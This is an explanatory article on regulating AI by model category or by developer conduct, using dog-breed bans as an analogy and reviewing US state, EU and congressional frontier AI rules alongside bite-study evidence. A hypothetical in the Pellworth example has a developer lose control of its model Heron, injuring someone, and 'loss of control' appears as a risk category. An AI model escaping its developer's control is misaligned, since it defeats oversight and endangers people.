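# Regulating AI by model category or by developer and deployer conduct

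## What is the difference between regulating a category of model and regulating conduct?

Towns that want fewer dog attacks can pass two main kinds of law. Some make it unlawful to own, keep or sell a pit bull, even if the dog is gentle and its owner is careful. Others allow any breed and penalise owners who fail to control their dogs. In Alberta, the City of Lethbridge's *Bylaw 6475* requires the owner of any dog to keep it from running at large, biting or injuring a person, or giving chase.

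Lawmakers face a similar choice with artificial intelligence. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote line by line. A general-purpose model can draft contracts or write software, and some of the same skill can help a criminal break into a computer network. A government worried about this can write a category rule, which covers a kind of thing, such as dogs of a certain breed or models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, whatever anyone does with them. It can also write a conduct rule, which requires, forbids or penalises particular behaviour by the people responsible. Many laws do both, because any rule involves two separate choices.

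### Trigger and duty

Lawmakers choose a rule's trigger, which is the fact that brings a model, company or use under the rule, and its duty, which is what the rule requires of those it covers. In a pit bull ban, the trigger is the dog's breed and the duty is not to keep the dog. Under Lethbridge's rule, the trigger is owning any dog and the duty is to control it.

A law can apply to a category and still regulate conduct. A town can, for instance, allow pit bulls on condition that owners license and confine them. Edmonton instead dropped its breed restrictions. According to the City of Edmonton's *Animal Care & Control* page, a dog becomes "restricted" only after a conviction for behaviour such as chasing, attacking or biting. The owner must then pay $250 a year for a licence and carry at least $1 million of liability insurance.

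The useful distinction between regulating a category and regulating conduct is whether a person can comply by taking care. In one sense every legal duty concerns conduct, since neither a dog nor a model can obey a law. A ban on pit bulls, for example, is a duty on people not to own them, and owners must give up their dogs however careful they are.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also distinguish a law's trigger from its substance. They note that a law could apply to any developer that has trained at least one very large model, yet impose duties that have little to do with that model, such as vetting staff who might sabotage the company's systems. The trigger is a category but the duties concern conduct, so calling the law "model-based" would describe only its trigger.

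### Some basic terms

The developer is the organisation that trains a model or substantially modifies it. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses the model in a product, service or task, such as a bank that uses it to answer customers. One company can be both. Statutes do not always use the words this way. California's 2025 frontier AI law, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses "deploy" to mean making a model available to third parties, which the developer usually does.

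Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is an amount, not a speed, so a slow computer running for a year can reach the same total as a fast one running for a week. A common legal threshold in the United States is 10^26 FLOP.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, but Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on how to define the term, found that people use it in two ways. Some people mean models at the current limit of what AI can do. Others mean any model above a certain level of risk, which would eventually include models far behind the state of the art. Statutes usually define the term by a training compute threshold. A fixed threshold does not rise as AI improves, so it works more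 like the risk-based definition, although compute is not itself a measure of risk.

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An open-weight model's weights are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model. The developer therefore no longer decides who deploys it and may not know who does.

### Four triggers

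An AI rule can apply because of a property of the model or the company, how the model is used, or a harm that has occurred.

A rule can depend on properties of a model, such as its training compute or its score on a test of dangerous skills. A capability threshold is the level of tested ability at which a duty begins. An entity-based rule depends on properties of a company, such as its revenue, headcount or research spending. A use-based rule depends on the purpose a system serves, such as hiring or lending. A harm trigger takes effect only after an injury, a loss or some other defined incident.

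*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, sorts the triggers for regulation a little differently, and its examples show that such triggers are common outside AI. US workplace safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury records. Children's products may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead, which a laboratory can test. The European Union applies extra scrutiny to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there. This last trigger is based on a product's reach, which falls between a property of the product and a use of it.

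The table pairs each of the four with two sorts of duty. The entries are illustrations, though a few resemble existing law.

| Trigger | Duty that restricts the thing itself | Duty about how people behave |
|---|---|---|
| Model: more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute | No one may release the model | The developer must publish a safety report before release |
| Company: more than $500 million in annual revenue | The company may not publish its models' weights | The company must write a safety plan and follow it |
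| Use: ranking job applicants | Employers may use only models on an approved list | The employer must check the rankings for bias |
| Harm: a serious injury | The developer must withdraw the model | The developer must report the injury within 15 days |

The revenue threshold in the company row defines a category of firms. It covers careful and reckless firms with the same sales, just as a pit bull ban covers both placid and vicious dogs. The row is easy to misread because a revenue threshold looks like a rule about people, and supporters of entity-based rules often present it as an alternative to rules about technology. Whether the rule as a whole regulates conduct depends on the duty attached to the threshold.

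### One company under each trigger

Suppose a company called Pellworth earns $300 million in 2026 and plans to spend $1.2 billion on AI research and development in 2027. In February 2027 it starts training a model, Heron. The first stage will take 8 × 10^25 FLOP. A second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, will take another 3 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

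The 10^26 threshold in California's law is a model trigger. The law counts later stages of training as well as the original run, and it covers a developer that has started training and intends to pass the threshold. Pellworth therefore comes under the law in February, on the day training begins. Heron would have stayed outside the law if it counted only the first stage. Under a capability threshold, Pellworth's duties would begin later. If it tests the finished model in July and finds that the model can break into well-defended networks, its duties begin in July, too late for any requirement about how to choose the training data or guard the model during training.

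Under a company trigger, the answer depends on which figure the law uses. California imposes its heavier duties only on frontier developers whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Pellworth's $300 million keeps it out of that group throughout 2027. If it releases Heron in September and ends the year with $700 million in revenue, the heavier duties begin in January 2028, when the model has already been on the market for four months. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording instead covers companies that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or plan to in the current one. Pellworth meets that test from January 2027, before Heron exists.

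In October, a retailer starts using Heron to rank job applicants. A rule on AI in hiring covers the retailer, as the deployer, from the first applicant. The rule applies regardless of Heron's training compute, so the retailer would have the same duties if it had used a simple scoring program that took a millionth of the compute to build. A restaurant that uses Heron to translate its menus has no duties under the rule. Some use-based proposals would also put duties on Pellworth, as the developer.

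The harm trigger first imposes a duty on 10 March 2028, when Pellworth discovers that it lost control of Heron during internal work and that someone was injured as a result. California gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report such an incident, so the report is due by 25 March. The limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting duty applies only to companies that have already met the compute test, so the harm trigger depends on the compute trigger. A rule that made anyone pay for the injuries they cause would not need the compute test.

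A rule can also be triggered by something between a property and a harm. The City of Calgary can declare an animal a nuisance if it repeatedly behaves threateningly or runs loose, and can then place specific controls on its owner even if the animal hasn't bitten anyone.

### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and proxies

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses harmful ones. Most rules are both. In *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft book chapter, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer accepted that pit bulls as a class were more dangerous than dogs in general, but added that many of them, probably most, were not dangerous at all. A ban on the breed covers those harmless dogs and misses every vicious dog of another breed.

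The errors arise because the trigger is a proxy, an easily observed fact that stands in for the one that matters. Schauer and Zeckhauser, in *Regulation by generalization* (2007), argue that law could hardly work without proxies. Voting ages stand in for maturity, though some 15-year-olds are more responsible than some 20-year-olds. Travellers may legally carry more than $10,000 in cash into or out of the United States, but they must report it because people who carry that much are more likely than others to be laundering money or dealing in drugs.

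Their argument also applies to conduct rules. The law forbids conduct such as driving above 65 miles per hour because it often, though not always, indicates unsafe driving. Most dogs running loose in Lethbridge on a given afternoon will presumably bite nobody. Requiring proof of the real wrong does not always remove the proxy either. Schauer and Zeckhauser compare Florida, where possession of more than 28 grams of cocaine counted as trafficking, with Illinois, where prosecutors had to prove an intent to sell. Illinois juries could infer the intent from the quantity, so a heavy user with a large supply ran much the same risk in both states.

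How much error is acceptable in a rule depends on how burdensome the duty is. Suppose that developers release 50 models in a year, that five of them are dangerous, and that a compute threshold covers ten models, including four of the dangerous ones. The rule then covers six harmless models and misses one dangerous one. If the duty is a report that costs $200,000 to prepare, including the harmless models costs $1.2 million, which may be worth paying for early information about the four dangerous ones. If the duty is a ban on release, the public loses six useful products, and the same threshold looks much worse. Schauer and Zeckhauser make the general point that a regulator should weigh how often false positives and false negatives occur and how much damage each does.

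Training compute is an indirect proxy for risk. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) explains that compute stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk. Criteria closer to risk are better targeted but harder to measure. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, can measure capability only afterwards, and has no settled method for measuring risk. The link between compute and capability can also weaken. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the compute used in the first stage of training as a proxy that went wrong, because later training and the computing power used when a model runs have both become more important.

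Drafters can choose whether to guard against covering too few models or too many. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares two versions of a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. An early version covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *or* could be expected to perform as well as a model of that size in 2024. It guarded against covering too few models by including capable ones trained with less compute. The final version covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *and* cost more than $100 million to train. It guarded against covering too many, because it would have exempted inexpensive models as computing became cheaper.

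Another method is to use the proxy for an initial sorting and base the final decision on other criteria. The City of Florence, Kansas' *Vicious Dogs Prohibited* ordinance bans vicious dogs and presumes that pit bulls are vicious, but an owner can rebut that presumption with evidence about a particular dog. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, in *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*, recommend something similar for AI, with compute as an initial filter and capability tests and exemptions to correct it. *Beyond Training* (2026) also keeps compute thresholds for screening models early, but says they cannot govern what happens after training.

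People also change their behaviour to stay under a known threshold. When US financial institutions had to report transactions above $10,000, many customers split large payments into smaller ones. Toner and Fist, who cite this example, expected AI developers to become equally inventive in counting compute if strict duties depended on the total.

### What each side claims

Supporters of model-based rules say that training can introduce dangers that a model's later users can neither see nor remove. If so, regulators should act before release and hold responsible the few companies able to train such models. A rule aimed at those companies also leaves millions of users free to adopt AI as they like. Developers can tell in advance whether the rule covers them, because they can count the computing operations (FLOP) they use in training.

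Supporters of regulating use argue that developers need freedom to experiment without licences and technical standards, and that the law should intervene when someone uses a model for a harmful purpose. Another argument is that fairness requires people to answer for what they themselves have done, not for belonging to a class whose other members tend to do wrong. Schauer and Zeckhauser, who reject this argument, attribute versions of it to the philosophers Douglas Husak and Judith Jarvis Thomson.

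Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that model thresholds go out of date too quickly, while rules on use burden a vast number of harmless activities and arrive too late for dangers that begin in training. They would instead regulate how the large companies at the frontier operate, since these companies change more slowly than their models do. They concede that this would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier.

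## Which AI rules attach to models, which to companies and which to uses?

Most frontier AI laws cover developers that train a model using more than a set amount of compute, and place heavier duties on those whose revenue or spending is above a threshold. These duties mostly concern the developer's conduct, such as writing a safety plan and reporting incidents. Rules on uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, are usually in separate statutes and apply regardless of the model's size. The European Union's AI Act contains both frontier model rules and use rules.

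| Rule | Trigger | Company-size filter | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^25 FLOP, rebuttable | None | Assess and reduce systemic risks | In force |
| EU AI Act, uses | Listed high-risk uses and banned practices | None | Safeguards for high-risk uses; no banned practices | Bans in force; high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
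| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | $500 million revenue for heavier duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Similar, with faster incident reports | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Similar, plus an independent audit | Signed July 2026 |
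| Great American AI Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | $500 million revenue | Safety framework, incident reports, audits | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Two tiers, by revenue and AI spending | Reports, audits, obedience to emergency orders | In House committee |
| Senate draft | Not public | Not public | Duty of care | Talks stalled in September |

### California, New York and Illinois

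California acted first, adopting SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they find and manage the worst risks.

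The framework must address catastrophic risk. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition limits what a developer must look for but doesn't affect which developers the law covers, so a large company must check for catastrophic risk even if its model could never cause such harm.

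New York started with a stricter bill. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It also defined the models it covered differently. Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the bill added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs to its compute threshold and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones at a fraction of the cost.

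Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. *The new frontier*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, dates the amendment to March 2026 and describes the result as a close match with California's law. The amendment removed the release ban and replaced the cost minimum and the provision on distilled models with California's wording. The act now covers models that pass 10^26 FLOP at low cost, but it no longer covers small distilled models, which can inherit much of a larger model's ability without a large training run of their own.

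*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frontier AI laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026, and some differences remain among them. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The New York act also lacks the whistleblower protections common elsewhere.

Illinois added compulsory audits with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act uses California's threshold and requires AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction does. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) treats the three statutes as an apparently coordinated set, with transparency from California, incident reporting and an oversight office from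 New York, and audits from Illinois. Legislators in California and New York had also considered compulsory audits, but CSIS found that they removed them before the bills became law.

Newer state bills have dropped duties that restricted models directly. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a requirement known as a "kill switch". None of the newer bills that CSIS examined from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York has one. The state laws that passed use a category of model to determine which developers they cover, then regulate those developers' conduct.

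### The European threshold

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Maldonado explains that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" by the same comparison, so the standard rises as the best models improve.

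Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year when the leading models use 20 times as much. The EU's presumption of systemic risk applies, but the company can argue that its model is well behind the leaders. California's law would not cover the same model. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP avoids the EU presumption, but European regulators can still designate it if they think it poses a systemic risk.

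The EU's presumption can be rebutted only with evidence about the model itself, just as the pit bull presumption in Florence, Kansas, can be rebutted only with evidence about the dog. A developer cannot leave the category by having good security or a careful safety team. Those matter only for the duties that follow, which are to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks.

The EU also defines harm more broadly on paper. CSIS points out that American bills set a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, whereas the EU includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. The gap is smaller in practice. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to comply with the Act, concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Most of the American bills also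 include the first three.

### Rules on uses

The AI Act's rules on uses do not depend on training compute. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including ranking job applicants, scoring exams and assessing creditworthiness. The company that supplies a system for one of these purposes and the organisation that uses it both have duties. Article 5 bans some practices altogether, whether the system is a frontier model or something far simpler. One banned practice is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them worse in unrelated settings.

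An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, changed when the high-risk duties start. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. The amendment also bans "nudification" apps, which generate nude images of real people, from 2 December 2026.

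American states have mostly regulated uses of AI in separate statutes from their frontier laws. Maldonado lists Colorado's law on automated decision-making technology, Illinois's amendments to its Human Rights Act and California's rules on automated decisions. All three depend on how people use a system, not on how a developer built it, and they address harms such as discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data, which the frontier laws do not treat as catastrophic risks. An employer that screens applicants with a small, cheap model may therefore have duties under one of these laws even though no frontier law covers the model's developer.

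Maldonado wants legislators to keep the two sets of rules separate, with cross-references where they help, so that the frontier category doesn't come to cover everything people dislike about AI. The drawback is that a company such as Pellworth, the imaginary developer of the Heron model, has to follow one statute when it trains Heron and another if it uses Heron to choose its own staff.

### Bills in Congress

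Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but members of the House have drafted two. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released one of them, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It uses California's compute threshold and revenue test. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year would have to publish a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Some of the draft's transparency provisions copy California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). The draft also adds licensed auditors and would let federal officials set minimum standards for what companies publish.

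On 23 July Obernolte introduced a second bill, the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as H.R. 9925. The bill omits the earlier draft's sections on schools, labour statistics and research funding. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 FLOP trigger, counting both the original training run and later training, but replaces the single revenue test with two tiers.

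Every developer above the compute threshold would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit. A company would count as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. A "very large" developer, for which the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion, would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess continuously whether its precautions are good enough.

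The spending test matters for a company that invests heavily before it earns much. Suppose the FRONTIER Act had been law for more than a year and Pellworth had spent $600 million on AI across 2025 and 2026. If it spends another $100 million a month in 2027, its total reaches $1 billion at the end of April. Pellworth becomes a large developer on 1 May and must publish its framework within 90 days, by 30 July, before it releases Heron in September. California's $500 million revenue test does not cover Pellworth until January 2028.

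Officials could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This is odd, because the bill requires them to consider advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold. There is also a case for raising a threshold as more models pass it. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The European Commission has more discretion, since Article 51(3) lets it amend the EU's thresholds without new legislation. California's law requires only an annual reassessment.

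The FRONTIER Act would also let the government restrict an individual model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend or limit a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Training compute determines which models the secretary may consider, but an order requires evidence about the particular model. Before the bill appeared, and soon after the government had used export controls against an Anthropic model, Bullock argued that Congress should replace such improvised measures with a proper statute.

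Both House proposals use the difference between developing AI and using it to decide which state laws survive. The Great American AI Act would, for three years, override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but leave laws on use and deployment alone. According to Roll Call, a document from Trahan's office listed the three state frontier laws and a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data among those affected. Bullock supports the draft's federal duties but opposes passing it in this form, because "specifically regulating" has no precedent in preemption clauses and courts would probably extend it well beyond the frontier laws.

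The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower. States could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports, but they could still regulate deployers and users. Colorado's law on automated decisions would stand, and California's law on training data probably would too, because it is not about catastrophic risk.

In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, worked on a bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the text, although the senators had not published it. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) described a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking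 reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a duty regulates conduct without a checklist, because a company complies if its precautions were reasonable. The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

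A few members of Congress prefer to restrict the technology itself. Gold reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pause AI development. Representative Ro Khanna proposed requiring certification for new models. A ban on superintelligence would be a category rule in both its trigger and its duty, because no developer could comply by building it carefully.

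None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that AI bills were still in committee and that Democrats would take control of both chambers in January. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of a Congress, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

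### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Two of the companies that these laws cover published their own ideas about scope. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that federal duties should apply to developers that both train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The compute figure in Anthropic's proposal matches the EU's, but the size test would exempt smaller companies completely, whereas California gives them lighter duties. A company with $400 million in AI revenue and a $900 million research budget could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and have no duties under the proposal. In California it would still have to publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents. Pellworth, with its $1.2 billion research budget, would come under both sets of rules.

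Anthropic says its proposal aims to cover models with dangerous capabilities, which it identifies for now by compute and company size. It suggests a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. The proposed duties include testing for four risks. One of these, the automation of AI research, is not a separate category in the state laws. The proposal also sets out ways for a government agency, acting directly or through the courts, to prohibit further releases by a developer whose models pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

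OpenAI wants capability to trigger regulation from the start. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national rules based on capability. They would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that develop the most capable systems, but not to start-ups or researchers far behind them. He also warned against turning frontier rules into restrictions on open-weight models, most of which, he wrote, compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier.

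Both proposals would regulate the companies that proposed them and spare most of their smaller competitors. This gives critics a reason for suspicion, though it doesn't settle whether the scope is right. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman quoted by Newsweek, complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate their own companies.

In the meantime OpenAI has supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which use training compute. Under a capability trigger, a developer cannot tell whether the law applies to it without an agreed test and a score that counts as dangerous, and Lehane's proposal specified neither.

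## Did banning dog breeds reduce injuries?

No study has shown that a breed ban reduced the total number of dog bites. Two studies, one Canadian and one Spanish, found fewer hospital admissions after laws that singled out certain breeds, but neither could separate the law's effect from other changes. The banned dogs usually cause a small share of bites, so a ban should have only a small effect on the total, and most of the studies could not have detected an effect that small.

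The result also depends on which injuries a study counts. In Missouri's larger communities, about 101 people per 100,000 went to an emergency department with a dog bite each year between 2010 and 2015. In Manitoba, Canada, hospitals admitted about three per 100,000. A ban on powerful dogs could reduce admissions and deaths while leaving total bites almost unchanged.

### Bites that needed treatment

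Denmark banned the breeding, import and new ownership of 13 dog breeds in mid-2010. Owners of pit bull terriers and Tosas had to have their dogs put down. Owners of the other breeds could keep theirs but had to muzzle and leash them in public. *The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites* (Nilson, Damsager and colleagues, 2018) counted dog bite patients at the emergency department in Odense, Denmark's third-largest city, from January 2002 to June 2015.

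There were 1,748 such people in the eight and a half years before the ban and 874 in the five years after it. The average per six months fell from 102.8 to 87.4, or 15%. Bites in private places fell by 18%, but bites in public fell by only 6%, which could easily be chance. If muzzles and leashes had caused the fall, bites should have fallen more in public than in private.

Bites might have been declining before the ban, so Nilson and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the pre-ban figures and compared the actual number of bites after the ban with the model's projection. Bites were about 8% below the projection in private places and about 22% above it in public, but neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% uncertainty interval ran from 49% below the projection to 56% above it in private places, and from 36% below to 105% above in public.

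These intervals are too wide to support the paper's conclusion that the ban seems to have had no effect. The results are roughly consistent with the law halving bites in private places or increasing them by half. The study also had no comparison city without a ban, and the hospital did not record the dogs' breeds. Most of the restricted breeds were still gradually dying out when the data ended.

In 1999 Spain passed a dangerous animals law that applied to owners of any breed, and in 2002 it added a list of breeds. *Spanish dangerous animals act* (Rosado, García-Belenguer and colleagues, 2007) examined 4,186 bites reported to health authorities in the region of Aragón from 1995 to 2004. In towns and villages, the yearly bite rate barely changed, from 71.8 per 100,000 people before the law to 73.0 after it. In and around the regional capital, it halved from 18.6 to 9.3.

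Rosado and colleagues tested both areas together and found no significant effect of the law. The rate around the capital still fell by more than half, from 14.8 in 2000 and 2001, when only the general rules applied, to 6.0 in 2003 and 2004, after the breed list. But these periods are short, and the area had few years of data from before the law. Publicity about dangerous dogs may also have encouraged people to report more bites, which would make any improvement look smaller than it was.

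The study is more informative about which dogs were biting. In Aragón's main cities after the law, listed breeds and their crosses caused 12 of the 228 bites for which the breed was known, or 5.3%. They made up 4.2% of registered dogs, so they bit about as often as their numbers would predict. German shepherds, which were not on the list and which Denmark did not ban either, caused about a fifth of the region's bites, more than their numbers would predict.

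In *Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities*, Wyker and Gupta compared places with and without breed restrictions, using records for 142 postal areas from 2010 to 2015. Both work for the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, an animal welfare charity. They matched the 48 areas that had restrictions with unrestricted areas that had similar shares of young boys, rented homes and households with dogs.

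After matching, the rate of emergency visits was 7.6% higher in areas with restrictions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3% lower to 20% higher. This interval is much narrower than those from Odense and is a good reason to doubt that breed restrictions greatly reduce treated bites.

Wyker and Gupta's study is weaker evidence that breed restrictions have no effect. It compared areas only while the restrictions were in force, so it could not show whether bites had fallen since the towns adopted them. Towns with many bites may be more likely to pass such a law, and a law that worked might only bring them down to the level of their neighbours. Some of the laws also allowed the listed breeds and only imposed fees, muzzles or insurance, which would make any effect of the outright bans harder to detect.

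The earliest evaluation was of the UK's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, which banned pit bull terriers and three rarer types. Doctors at one urban emergency department recorded 134 consecutive bites by mammals, including people, before the Act and another 134 two years later. Dogs caused 99 of the first group and 98 of the second. Because the doctors stopped at 134 both times, the share of all patients who came in with bites is more useful than these counts. It was 1.2% before the Act and 1.23% after, and each sample took about three months to collect. In both periods, most of the biting dogs were not of the banned types.

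### Bites that put people in hospital

Winnipeg, Manitoba's capital, banned pit bull-type dogs in 1990, and 15 other places in the province later passed bans. Researchers counted 838 hospital admissions for dog bites between 1984 and 2006. The yearly rate was 3.47 per 100,000 people in places and years without a ban and 2.84 in those with one, which is 18% lower.

That comparison favours the bans because most of the people living under one were in Winnipeg, and cities already had lower admission rates than the countryside. In the places that passed bans, the researchers found no significant difference between admission rates before and after.

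A comparison of Winnipeg with Brandon, Manitoba's second-largest city, which never banned pit bulls, gave a more encouraging result. Winnipeg's rate of hospital admissions for dog bites was 1.29 times Brandon's before the ban and 1.10 times afterwards, a relative fall of about 15%. Among people under 20, the ratio fell from 1.28 to 0.92, a relative fall of 28%. In 1994, Brandon introduced a dangerous dog law that named no breeds, so for most of the period Winnipeg improved relative to a city that was also regulating dogs.

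The researchers also looked at treatment to prevent rabies, which people receive after minor bites as well as severe ones, and after bites by other animals. They expected the ban to have little effect on this treatment, and Winnipeg's rate rose slightly relative to Brandon's. This is consistent with the ban preventing severe bites in particular. But the two cities' rates could have diverged for many other reasons, and the researchers did not know how strictly Winnipeg enforced its ban, how much its pit bull population fell or how many of the admissions pit bulls had caused.

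The largest fall came in Catalonia, another Spanish region. *Decline in hospitalisations due to dog bite injuries in Catalonia, 1997–2008*, by Villalbí, Cleries and colleagues, found that hospital admissions for dog bites fell 38%, from 1.80 per 100,000 people a year in 1997–1999 to 1.11 in 2006–2008. The 22% fall in Barcelona was not statistically significant. In the rest of the region, the rate declined throughout the period.

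Catalonia restricted certain dogs rather than banning them. It put 13 breeds on a list of potentially dangerous dogs, along with dogs of a certain build and any dog that a vet declared dangerous after it had been aggressive. Owners of these dogs needed a licence, insurance, a psychological certificate and a clean criminal record, and had to muzzle and leash the dogs in public. At the same time, the new rules required every dog owner to have their dog identified and made them responsible for what it did.

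Barcelona enforced the rules with 1,400 to 1,700 fines a year for minor dog offences, many for letting dogs off the leash. It had only 880 licensed dangerous dogs in 2008, so a large share of the fines probably went to owners of other dogs. Villalbí and colleagues had no comparison region and could not tell which of the rules, if any, caused the decline. The result supports stricter regulation of dogs in general, but not regulation by breed in particular.

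Ireland had the opposite result with a milder law. Regulations from 1998 require certain breeds to be muzzled and on a short lead in public, with a handler over 16 who can control the dog, according to a government reply recorded by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2015). In *Human hospitalisations due to dog bites in Ireland (1998-2013)*, Súilleabháin (2015) counted 3,164 admissions from 1998 to 2013. The rate rose from 4.65 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 5.64 in 2013, according to The Irish Times' *Dangerous dogs alert after 50% rise in hospitalisations*.

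Súilleabháin concluded that the law was ineffective and might even be contributing to the rise in admissions. The figures cannot establish either claim, because they begin in the year the law took effect and admissions might have risen faster without it.

England's record has the same limitation. Tulloch, Oxley and colleagues note in *Dog-related deaths registered in England and Wales from 2001 to 2021* that hospital admissions for dog bites and strikes in England doubled between 1998 and 2018. The 1991 Act was in force throughout and did not stop serious bites from becoming more common, but it may have reduced those by the banned types. James McNally, a witness before a House of Commons committee, agreed that bites and deaths caused by the banned dogs had fallen. He also said that deaths from all dog attacks had held steady at about three a year before reaching ten in the latest year.

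### How large a fall should a ban cause?

Even a well-enforced ban can prevent only some of the bites by the banned dogs. Some owners keep their dogs illegally or under an exemption, and others buy a different dog, which may also bite. The expected fall in injuries is therefore:

banned dogs' share of injuries × share of those dogs removed × share of their risk avoided after replacement

Suppose a city has 1,000 treated dog bites a year, and 80 of them (8%) come from breeds it then bans. The ban removes 70% of those dogs, which had caused 56 of the bites. Their owners replace them with dogs that cause half as many bites, or 28. The city's total therefore falls by 28 bites, or 2.8% (8% × 70% × 50%).

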